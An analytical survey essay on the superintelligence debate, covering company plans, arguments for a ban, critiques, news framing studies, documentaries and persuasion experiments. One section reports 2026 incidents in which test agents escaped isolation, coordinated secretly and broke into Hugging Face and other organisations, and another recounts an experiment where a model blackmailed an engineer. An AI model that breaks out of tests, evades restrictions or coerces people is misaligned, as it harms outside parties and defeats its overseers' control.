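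Rehak objects to talk of disappearing jobs because it leaves out the people who eliminate them. Managers decide whether to replace workers with machines, and laws and taxes affect that decision. He also argues that automation has usually changed jobs gradually, leaving a few good positions and many worse ones. This argument relies on past automation and would be weaker if machines came to do most new jobs as well.

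Altman proposed that researchers first solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably acts on "what we collectively really want over the long-term", and that companies then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He did not explain what would happen if competition forced companies to make it widely available before researchers had solved alignment.

The first step also assumes that people collectively want something. Rehak gives the example of a city that asks AI to plan better streets. Somebody must first decide how to weigh parking against parks and drivers' convenience against cyclists' safety. If the AI recommended a city without cars, residents would immediately argue about the priorities its designers had given it. An AI could show people the consequences of each choice, but it could not settle their disagreement. Altman seems to have recognised the problem, because he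 urged the world to start discussing the limits soon.

He was also unclear about what people would contribute. He wrote that OpenAI was building "a brain for the world" and that the only limit would be good ideas, which people would supply. But in the same essay he expected machines to start producing new insights in 2026.

### Altman and the merge

In a 2017 post called "The Merge", five years before ChatGPT, Altman predicted that people and machines would combine. He argued that this was probably the best outcome available, because two species competing for dominance would come into conflict. Musk had founded Neuralink on a similar argument a year earlier. Altman later wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the merge happens slowly" and that some people would probably choose to "plug in".

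In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was investing in Merge Labs, a company that works on brain-computer interfaces. *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) described these interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is one of Merge Labs' founders in a personal capacity. The company raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines*.

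The method would differ from Neuralink's. One of the founders, Mikhail Shapiro, has worked on genetically altering cells to respond to ultrasound, which might avoid putting electrodes into the brain. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* reports that Altman said he "would definitely not sew something" to his brain. He wanted to think of a question and have ChatGPT respond, and suggested the device might be "read-only", able to read from his brain but not write to it.

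A read-only device would protect users from one danger of merging, because the machine could not send signals into their brains to change what they want. But it would also do little to merge them with the machine. By Erler and Müller's test, it would be closer to a tool, like a faster keyboard for a separate machine, and it would not help its user follow the machine's reasoning.

### The case for refusal

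Some people thought no company should build superintelligence, however it described the result. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on their most powerful AI systems for at least six months. The environmental writer Bill McKibben welcomed the letter in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*. He argued that "humans are good enough" and that their limits are part of what makes them human. He accepted that people might solve their problems more slowly without AI, but thought only shareholders gained from being first to solve them.

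McKibben's argument applies to human enhancement as well as to superintelligence, and it doesn't depend on any forecast of disaster. But delay also hurts people other than shareholders. Someone with an incurable disease has a strong interest in a faster cure, even if humanity as a whole can wait.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the opposite kind of case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They did not think human intelligence was good enough. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

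1. Engineers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they do not know exactly what goals a system acquires.
2. Training that rewards one thing can produce a desire for something else. Evolution favoured people who ate energy-rich food, and people then invented sweeteners that contain no energy.
3. A superintelligence would therefore probably end up with goals its makers never intended.
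4. Almost any such goal would be easier to achieve with more resources and without people able to interfere.
5. Engineers could not learn from a failure, because a superintelligence that escaped control would leave nobody able to try again.

The authors wanted an international treaty to halt the work. Governments would monitor all large collections of advanced AI chips and be prepared to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. In the meantime, they wanted scientists to look for ways to make people more intelligent, for example through biotechnology, so that cleverer researchers might eventually solve the problem.

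The second step shows that goals can differ from those intended, but not by how much. People who use sweeteners still eat, and most still care for their children, which evolution also favoured. Critics also doubt the fifth step, arguing that if systems become dangerous gradually, engineers will see smaller failures first and can correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system too weak to escape gives limited evidence about one strong enough to do so. Much of the disagreement is about how similar the last safe system would be to the first dangerous one, which nobody can measure in advance.

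Their plan for human enhancement relies on the treaty to prevent a problem Bostrom had noticed, that cleverer scientists might build superintelligence sooner. The treaty might have to last for decades while gene-edited children grew up, unless scientists found a way to enhance adults.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter demand that attracted much wider support. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which should remain in place until two conditions had been met:

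- There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
- There is "strong public buy-in".

Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did people who otherwise rarely agree, including the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The prohibition is conditional and covers only superintelligence. Its introduction says AI tools could bring great benefits to health and prosperity, so supporters of Engelbart's kind of amplification could sign the statement too.

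The signatories did not say how many scientists make a consensus, or whether the public of one country could approve a machine that might endanger everyone. The first condition is also hard to meet under a prohibition, because scientists usually establish that something is safe by testing it. A drug company must show that its drug is safe before selling it, but it is allowed to make the drug first. Researchers could test weaker systems and try to prove general results about control, although Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this isn't enough. Unlike the three company plans, the second condition gives the public a veto even if the scientists are satisfied.

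### AI as normal technology

Other critics thought that both the promises and the warnings overstated the machines' power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they meant that people would take decades to absorb AI and could stay in control while they did, not that it was unimportant.

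They distinguished between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to use it well. The last step is slow. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and courts are especially cautious, partly for legal reasons.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separated intelligence from power. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but they can do far more because they have better tools and institutions. On this view, a very capable machine would not automatically control anything, since people could limit its access and use other machines to watch it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results, which resembles Licklider's partnership. They favored policies that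 make society more resilient over policies that concentrate AI in a few approved hands.

The usual reply is that AI, unlike electricity, can help with its own adoption. A sufficiently capable AI might redesign the factory, which an electric motor couldn't do. An AI company also doesn't have to wait for hospitals and courts to adopt AI before it uses its own systems to do research. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with the *AI 2027* team, whose widely read scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that if this happened soon the result would not be normal. They mainly disagree about whether and when such a system will exist.

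### Ideologies and interests

In a 2024 article, Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres asked why anyone wanted to build AGI. They traced the aim to a "TESCREAL bundle" of overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argued that several of these inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, particularly the ambition to improve the human species and the ranking of people by intelligence. They thought the promise of utopia for future people distracted from the harm AI does to people now.

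Defenders of these movements answer that the label lumps opponents together. Yudkowsky, a leading rationalist, wants superintelligence banned, while some transhumanists want it as soon as possible. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, also spend a great deal on fighting malaria and relieving other present suffering. The origin of an idea also does not settle whether it is true, so someone who learned about the risk of extinction from a eugenicist could still be right to worry.

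Gebru and Torres also made an argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers normally define what a product is for and test whether it does that safely. They can't do this for a machine that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list every situation to test it in. Gebru and Torres therefore recommended building systems with a limited and well-defined purpose. Suleyman made a similar recommendation a year later, but he kept the word superintelligence, whereas Gebru and Torres would have abandoned the aim altogether.

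James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, objected to the politics of such forecasts in an essay summarised in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* He observed that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often building it, and that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. The first observation fits Altman better than Yudkowsky, who runs no AI company, or Hinton, who left Google to speak freely. A warning may also be correct even if a company profits from it.

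Rehak rejected predictions of both salvation and extinction. He argued that AI systems have no intentions of their own and serve only the purposes people give them. In his view, describing them as agents that "decide" things draws attention away from the organisations that build and use them. He wanted the public to discuss surveillance, badly paid data work, energy use and the concentration of corporate power instead.

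His point about responsibility does not depend on his view of what the systems can do, because a company is responsible for its product however capable it is. He described language models as programs that recombine their training texts one likely word at a time and are useful mainly for entertainment, inspiration, programming help and spam. But by the time his article appeared in June 2025, companies were selling models that could use other software to carry out long tasks.

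### The search for inevitability

Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for assumptions that the manifestos from MIRI, Marc Andreessen and DAIR had in common, taking each text to represent one camp. They asked the same questions of each under four headings:

- **Vision of the future:** what society would look like, and whether AI is a solution, a threat or a means of progress.
- **Social order:** who wins, who loses and which values matter.
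- **Science and technology:** whether AI continues earlier progress or breaks with it.
- **Determinism and agency:** whether AI's course is inevitable or people can change it.

On social order, the texts differed over who would hold power and who should. MIRI thought whoever controlled superintelligence would have great power briefly, before it passed to the machines. Andreessen saw markets as the way "we take care of people we don't know". DAIR wanted the communities affected by a technology to help plan the research and to be paid for their help.

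Under the last heading, Oldenburg and Papyshev judged all three texts to be deterministic. MIRI presents catastrophe as certain unless people adopt its remedy, and DAIR does the same with deeper inequality. Andreessen presents abundance as certain and says only regulators could prevent it. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this determinism leaves too little room for other policies.

The finding is weaker than it sounds, because people can warn of a disaster and still believe it can be prevented. MIRI asks governments to halt the work, which would be pointless if it thought the outcome was fixed. DAIR explicitly rejects the idea that AI is inevitable, yet the researchers still labeled it deterministic. By this standard, almost any urgent demand for change would count as deterministic. The label suits Andreessen better, since he treats one path as the natural course of progress and every alternative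 as an obstacle. The analysis also rests on one text per camp and on the researchers' own reading of it.

They found similar assumptions in government policy. They thought the European Union's AI Act relied too much on sorting systems into risk categories in advance. Brazil treated AI as necessary for economic progress, China as necessary for social stability and modernisation, and Russia as a way to avoid depending on Western companies. They viewed the British institute that grew out of Hogarth's taskforce more favourably, because it studied present harms as well as possible catastrophes.

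Oldenburg and Papyshev recommended that governments record what AI systems do, test rules on a small scale and revise them. They acknowledged the main objection, that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. In response, they compared AI to nuclear power, where regulators tightened the rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island, but they admitted that the comparison might fail because people survived nuclear accidents and could study them. Their approach works as long as the first serious AI accidents are small enough to learn from.

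### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could attack computers. The agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

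Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had also broken into three outside organisations during tests that the company's staff had set up wrongly.

These incidents support part of each side's case. As Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, the agents pursued a goal in a way their makers had not intended and did not notice in time. But they did not try to take power from people, and the engineers were able to investigate and try again. Narayanan and Kapoor see failures of access and supervision as ordinary problems with known kinds of remedies. Slow adoption gave no protection, however, because the agents did the damage before anyone had adopted them. Rehak's claim that machines only pursue purposes set by people is true here only in a limited sense, because people set the test but nobody chose to attack Hugging Face. He is still right that OpenAI, not its software,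 is responsible for the attack.

Soon after the break-in, Altman was talking about what might follow superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that he had thought about "the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade. It also noted that comments by him and Musk had brought new attention to the word "singularity".

OpenAI also slowed down. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and in late September it paused more work after another agent got around its restrictions. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October. The pauses were voluntary and OpenAI could end them when it chose, but they count against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop.

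### Pacing the frontier and the White House accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to contribute to their own improvement. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advanced, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match this and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". A few days later Zuckerberg suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.

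Amodei's proposal is closer to Hogarth's from 2023 than to the call for a prohibition. Companies would still build more powerful systems, but at a pace that lets people check them. The second and third steps are the hard ones, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The same day, he promised never to "stifle" AI.

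The accord made the word "superintelligence" official, though most AI researchers had avoided it twenty years earlier, but did not adopt the policy of those who had used the word as a warning. It deals with how companies supervise their systems and leaves them to decide whether to build superintelligence. According to press reports, it does not require scientific consensus or public consent before they build it. The accord is closest to the third position in the dispute, that superintelligence should be built to serve people, and it makes the companies largely responsible for ensuring that it does.

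Oldenburg and Papyshev could not say how pictures of the future reach policymakers. Here at least one route was visible, since the company heads signed the document beside the president. In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

The term has been less accepted abroad. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries and said both sides had agreed to the name. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

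## News coverage and documentaries, 2016 to 2026

By September 2026 "Super Intelligence" was in the title of a White House accord, but newspapers had seldom mentioned the idea in the decades before. Journalists wrote about AI mostly as a business and a branch of science. Several documentary makers focused more on machines that might escape human control.

### What newspapers printed

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched all of the more than three million articles the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three people to judge each one. The judges rated how pessimistic or optimistic each paragraph was on a five-point scale and marked any hopes and concerns it expressed, from a list that included the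 singularity and the merging of people with AI.

Articles about AI became much more common from late 2009. Over the thirty years studied, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share that mentioned a loss of control more than tripled after the 1980s, but from a very low level. There were only 231 such mentions in all, in less than 3 per cent of the paragraphs.

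Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers counted a concern if even one of the three judges marked it. They tested this rule on military uses of AI and found that 81 per cent of the marked paragraphs expressed the concern. Requiring two judges to agree removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases. If the one-judge rule was equally accurate for loss of control, about 187 of the 231 mentions were genuine.

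Some of the categories also mixed different futures. "Positive impact on work" covered AI that makes people's work easier and AI that frees them from working at all. Robotic limbs for disabled people counted as a positive kind of merging, so the growth Fast and Horvitz found in that category does not show that readers heard more about Kurzweil's future. The category closest to intelligence amplification was the hope that AI would help people make better decisions.

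The cause of the increase after 2009 is uncertain. The increase followed both advances in machine learning and a front-page story about the meeting Horvitz himself convened to discuss fears like Bill Joy's.

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, studied a sample of 399 whole articles published between January 2009 and September 2018 in USA Today, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and the Washington Post. They reported that their search found 2,485 articles, but their counts for the five newspapers add up to 2,211. About two-thirds of those 2,211 came from the New York Times, so the sample was less varied than the list of newspapers suggests.

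Business was the main topic of 143 articles, science and technology of 96, and threats of 34. About 53 per cent of the articles mentioned a benefit and 48 per cent a risk. Journalists wrote more concretely about misuse, job losses and privacy than about any benefit, but they were vague about threats to human existence. They cited people from companies in 65 per cent of the articles and scientists in 29 per cent.

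Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to sort 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, published between January 2010 and May 2021. The software gave each word in an article a weight. In its usual form, the calculation is

weight = frequency of the word in the article × log(number of articles ÷ number of articles containing the word)

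Using base-10 logarithms, the weighting multiplies a word's frequency by 2 if the word occurs in 31 of the 3,098 articles, but by only about 0.5 if it occurs in 1,000 of them, because common words do less to distinguish one article from another. The software then sorted articles with similar weights into 14 groups, and the researchers named each group based on its ten leading words. For example, "chess", "poker" and "champion" indicated a frame about games.

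The largest group, with 691 articles, was "Robots in Culture", which included science fiction. Research came next with 564. Other groups dealt with consumer products, government, business, entertainment, health care, weapons and competition with China. No group was specifically about superintelligence, but the software put each article in only one group, so a report on a computer's victory at Go that ended with a warning about superintelligence would probably have counted as an article about games.

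Nguyen and Hekman also found that coverage became more critical over time. More than half the articles mentioned at least one of four risks. Biased data was the most common, ahead of surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and disinformation. But the researchers searched only for those four, so their ranking can't show whether journalists wrote more about bias than about job losses or losing control of machines.

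### How much of it concerned superintelligence

All three studies suggest that superintelligence was a minor subject before ChatGPT. Their results cannot be combined to show a trend, because one counted paragraphs, another classified articles by hand, and the third grouped articles by vocabulary. "Threats" could also include dangers from ordinary machines.

*From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware study of three newspapers and a cable news network, found that most of the coverage was positive, but that "Pandora's box", or science out of control, was one of the two most common frames. That frame is broader than the idea of godlike machines, because a journalist can write about runaway science without mentioning a machine more intelligent than people.

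Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published in the year before generative AI took off. They found a cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses and present effects than to speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people commenting on a product were its developers or vendors. All of the articles predate the company manifestos about superintelligence.

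*A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) examines British news about generative AI, which produces text and images. Its frames include "Human-Like" and "Revolutionary". Neither means superintelligence, since a chatbot can seem human without surpassing anyone. *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* (2026) examines 44 stories about AI in journalism and finds that economic development and competitiveness was a common frame at Al Jazeera English and the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. A count of frames that included coverage of the break-ins and the White House accord of 2026 might look quite different.

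Counting frames also leaves out how much each article mattered. A long front-page investigation and a short item near the back each count as one article, however many people read them. An article can also mention a fear in order to dismiss it. Fast and Horvitz noticed something similar with complaints about slow progress in AI, where many recent articles were recalling old disappointments rather than reporting new ones.

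A count of newspaper articles does not measure public opinion. To see whether the trend extended beyond the newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to recognise mentions of loss of control, ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, and found that mentions rose there too. Reddit users may have been reacting to the newspapers, or both may have been reacting to the same events. Chuan and colleagues said they did not assume that news coverage had caused people's opinions.

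### Four hopes and four fears

In a 2019 study of fiction and non-fiction about AI, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal identified four hopes and paired each with a fear. Nguyen and Hekman thought the same themes appeared in the news. The table's third column relates the pairs to the futures in this dispute.

| Hope | Fear | Where it appears in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: people live much longer | Inhumanity: they lose what made them human | Kurzweil's merger, and de Garis's mother who alters her baby's brain |
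| Ease: machines do the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more | Altman's gentle singularity, and Zuckerberg's "dole" |
| Gratification: machines satisfy people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another | Suleyman's AI companion |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: the machines turn on people | National races to build superintelligence, and Hogarth's God-like AI |

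According to Cave and Dihal, each hope for AI has a matching fear, and control separates the two. For example, a machine that does all the work brings people ease if they control it, but may make them obsolete if they do not.

Godlike machines fit several of the pairs, but intelligence amplification doesn't fit any of them well. Licklider wanted machines to take over clerical work so that people could do more thinking, so ease was a means for him and not the goal. Dominance is about power over other people, but Engelbart wanted people to solve shared problems. Storytellers may also find amplification less useful, because it is hard to build a plot around a person who thinks somewhat better with a computer.

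"Uprising" is also a misleading name for the danger that Wiener described, since his machine does harm by obeying.

### Documentaries before ChatGPT

*Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), by the American director Chris Paine, covers AI's benefits but focuses on its dangers. Musk appears in it and paid to make it free online for its first weekend. Ray Kurzweil and the robot builder Hiroshi Ishiguro also appear, as they had in *Plug & Pray* eight years earlier.

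In *iHuman* (2019), the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei focused more on how AI lets some people control others. She interviewed Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Ben Goertzel, who by then appeared regularly in such films. *We Need to Talk About A.I.* (2020), by the New Zealand director Leanne Pooley, returned to the question of whether machines might surpass people. It features Keir Dullea, who played the astronaut threatened by a computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

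The documentary *I Am Human* (2019) covers the merging of humans and machines. It follows three patients through experimental brain treatments and discusses how such technology could restore sight or treat disease. Like the implants of 2026, these treatments were meant to restore abilities, not to let healthy people keep up with AI.

### *The AI Doc*

Daniel Roher, who had won an Oscar for the documentary *Navalny*, made *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* with Charlie Tyrell. Focus Features released it in American cinemas on 27 March 2026 and advertised its subject as "the most urgent challenge facing humanity today".

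Roher presents himself in the film as an ordinary person who is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his son will live in. According to WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI* (2026), the film-makers interviewed more than 40 people and produced about 3,300 pages of transcripts. One producer sent over 80 emails to leading figures in AI in 2023 and got six replies. Those six eventually helped the team reach the heads of the companies.

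Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Movie Review*, describes the order of the film in detail:

1. **Pessimists.** Eliezer Yudkowsky and others explain why a superintelligent machine might kill everyone. Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher, says it need not hate people, any more than road builders hate the ants in their way.
2. **Optimists.** Roher panics and asks whether there is any way to be hopeful. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and others answer that technology has made life better before and will do so again.
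3. **Critics of present AI.** The linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others raise deepfakes, inequality, and the water and power that AI uses.
4. **The race.** Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argues for a narrow path between unrestricted development and a complete halt.
5. **Company heads.** Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answer friendly questions. Zuckerberg declined to take part, and Musk agreed but was then too busy.
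6. **A call to action.** After a false ending full of hopeful babies, the film urges viewers to contact Congress and support an international treaty.

Roher also asks the interviewees whether they would have a child now. Many of those who fear extinction say no, while nearly all the optimists say there has never been a better time. The question makes their forecasts easy to understand, but their answers also depend on how much they want children.

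The title combines "apocalypse" and "optimist", and Roher concludes that disaster is possible but people can still prevent it. According to Reality TV World's *Sundance movie review*, experts recommend five forms of action at the end of the film.

Of the five positions in the dispute, refusal and superintelligence that serves people have the clearest advocates, while intelligence amplification gets less attention. MIRI, which published a guide to the film, quotes a line from it in which AI turns from "a bicycle for the mind" into a "self-driving rocket ship". The bicycle was Steve Jobs's image for the personal computer, so the line presents amplification as a stage people are about to leave behind. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, comes closer to Engelbart when she asks what people want AI to do for them.

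Musk, the best-known advocate of merging with AI, does not appear in the film, and the successor position is hard to find in descriptions of it. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, promises viewers an awesome future, though his movement had earlier written that it was not particularly attached to biological life.

The order and number of speakers don't show how much time each position received. If the film's 104 minutes had been all interviews, divided equally among 40 people, each would have spoken for about two and a half minutes. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* says that Gebru appears only briefly and that the film never fully explains her view.

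### Whether the film was fair

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called "AI Panic", accused the film of false balance in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*. *False balance* means treating two sides as equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one. She objected that the film placed Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Yudkowsky, whom she called "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic".

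Yudkowsky did write one, but Hinton and Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, share his fear of extinction. To prove false balance, Weiss-Blatt would have to show that the evidence against their view is overwhelming, as it is against the claim that vaccines cause autism. She argues that the pessimists have not proved their case, which is a weaker point because nobody has proved the opposite either.

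She makes a better case that the film left out information viewers needed. The film places Harris between the pessimists and the optimists, and it ends with his call to action and a QR code that leads to a website. It does not mention that his organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly to coordinate messages among people concerned about extinction. According to Techdirt, the producers also said that Harris had approached them about AI after ChatGPT came out, and that one of his presentations led them to choose the subject. This makes him a poor choice for a neutral guide, though it does not make his arguments wrong.

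Weiss-Blatt also disputes three statements that nobody in the film challenges:

- **An AI system learned to blackmail an engineer "on its own".** She replies that researchers at Anthropic tried hundreds of prompts to produce this result in a fictional company. It is possible that nobody trained the system to blackmail people and that the researchers still put it under extreme pressure. The test shows that such behaviour can occur, but not how often it would in normal use. A few months after the film opened, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without instructions to do so, which supports the general worry but not the film's account of this experiment.
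- **Selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI.** She points out that laws on consumer protection, discrimination and privacy already apply to AI. The slogan is better as a complaint that American companies can build a powerful model without a safety inspection, but the film's version does not say that.
- **Data centres may leave people without drinking water.** She cites figures from Maricopa County in Arizona, where data centres used about 905 million gallons in a year and golf courses used 29 billion. A small share of a county's water can still be a problem for one town, but someone who makes that claim should name the town.

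Mowshowitz called the film "a brilliant piece of work" and thought it treated people fairly, mainly because people on opposing sides of the debate liked it. Verdon, who wants faster development, found it fairly balanced, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI, which wants a ban, recommended it highly. Their praise is good evidence that neither man felt misrepresented. But both expect AI to become extraordinarily powerful, so it does not show that the film was fair to people who doubt that it will. For that, he would also need approval from Bender and Gebru, whose concerns he describes partly as "boogeymen".

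Mowshowitz also infers from the optimists' weak answers that they have no good arguments against the danger. He acknowledges the economist Robin Hanson's point that better arguments exist, but says nobody in the film seems to have made them. But the editors used only a small part of 3,300 pages of transcript, so they may have cut better arguments.

Other critics saw the same interviews differently. Metro Weekly's *The AI Doc Explores Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called the pessimists more realistic, because most of their scenarios involve companies putting profit before safety. ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) said Roher's middle position could seem noncommittal but reflected real uncertainty. The New York Times found the film often interesting but more confusing than clarifying, according to LiFO's *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες*. Counting each side's minutes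 and the claims that went unanswered would help show how evenly Roher treated them, but not how much time each side deserved, which depends on the strength of their arguments.

### *Ghost in the Machine*

In *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at the same Sundance festival, Valerie Veatch challenges the idea that minds can be ranked by intelligence. Most of the speakers in *The AI Doc* share that idea, and Roher relies on it when he asks whether machines more intelligent than people will save or destroy humanity. Veatch asks where the idea came from and connects it to eugenics and to the Silicon Valley founders who advocated eugenics. Gebru and Torres had made a similar historical argument two years earlier.

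If intelligence is not a single quantity, both main visions of the future need restating. It would make no sense to call a machine a trillion times more intelligent than a person. Someone who wants to amplify human intelligence would have to say which tasks people should do better, and who decides that those tasks matter.

Veatch's history does not remove the danger, though, because a machine can break into computers or outwit its supervisors without ranking anywhere on a general scale of intelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not strictly need such a scale either, because it compares performance field by field. The history is a stronger objection to the view, held by de Garis's Cosmists, that greater intelligence gives a being greater value.

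Engadget preferred Veatch's film, *Ghost in the Machine*, for its account of the forces behind AI. It reported in March that the film would open in cinemas in the summer and air on American public television in the autumn.

### How many people watched

*The AI Doc* opened in 786 cinemas and took $646,020 in its first weekend, according to The Numbers. It took $1,271,825 in total, all in the United States. At $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 admissions, and an average of fewer than 70 people per cinema over the opening weekend.

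The A.V. Club's *You Can See Everything is making box office history* (2026) notes that documentaries had been struggling in cinemas. But Fuster (2026), in *'You Can See Everything' Earns Largest Doc Opening in 13 Years*, reports that another documentary took $15 million on its opening weekend that October, about 23 times as much as Roher's.

Cinema ticket sales also leave out people who watched *The AI Doc* at home. It later streamed on Peacock and could be rented from Apple, Amazon and YouTube. That audience may have been much larger, but its size does not seem to be public. Critics mostly liked the film. Apple TV's page for it lists 49 favourable reviews out of 56, though reviews don't show how many people watched it or changed their minds.

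Harris told the Associated Press, in the article WTOP News carried, that he hoped the film would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* had done for climate change. Audience size alone could not show whether it had, because some viewers may have bought tickets because they were already worried about AI, and others may have watched without changing their views.

A film can also have influence by reaching very few people. In 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a thriller about a teenager who breaks into a military computer, and asked his generals whether that could really happen. They looked into it and told him the problem was worse than he thought. The following year he signed a directive on computer security.

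## Experiments on how accounts of AI change opinion, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, several teams have tested whether accounts of AI change people's opinions by choosing at random what each participant reads or watches. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so if their opinions differ afterwards, the text or film is the likely cause. Other teams have questioned a single audience before and after, which is easier to arrange but harder to interpret.

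### From one sentence to four hundred words

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil (2021) used a national online survey of Americans to test whether a single sentence about AI could change support for developing it. Some people read a hopeful sentence, that AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read a fearful one, that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and could "spell the end of humanity". Support was 58 per cent among people who read neither sentence, 59 per cent among those who read the hopeful one and 55 per cent among those who read the fearful one. Some people also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film machines, but the researchers found that the pictures did not influence opinion.

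Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen suspected that one sentence was too little to persuade anyone. In a May 2024 survey, published in 2025, they gave some Americans a 426-word mock news article on the benefits of AI and others a 405-word article on its risks. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. On education, for example, the first said lessons would be tailored to each student, while the second said students might no longer learn to write. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

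The table gives the average difference from the control group, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Question | After the positive article | After the negative article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI have good effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support further development? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
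| Is federal regulation important? | No clear effect | +0.21 |
| Does science solve problems more than it creates them? | No clear effect | −0.22 |
| Should scientists understand all future problems before releasing more AI? | No clear effect | +0.31 |

These effects are much larger than those of the single sentences. The statement in the last row also matters for the case for refusal because it resembles the Future of Life Institute's demand for scientific consensus before anyone builds superintelligence.

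The second and third rows are identical, and the article gives the same p values for both. One of these rows may be wrong, since a copying mistake seems more likely than two questions producing the same results by chance.

A more serious problem is that the researchers removed people who skipped the articles but kept equally impatient people in the control group, which had no article to skip. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page, a lenient cutoff since most people need nearly two minutes to read 426 words. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 for the positive article and 877 for the negative one. If the groups were the same size at the start, each article group lost about a third of its people.

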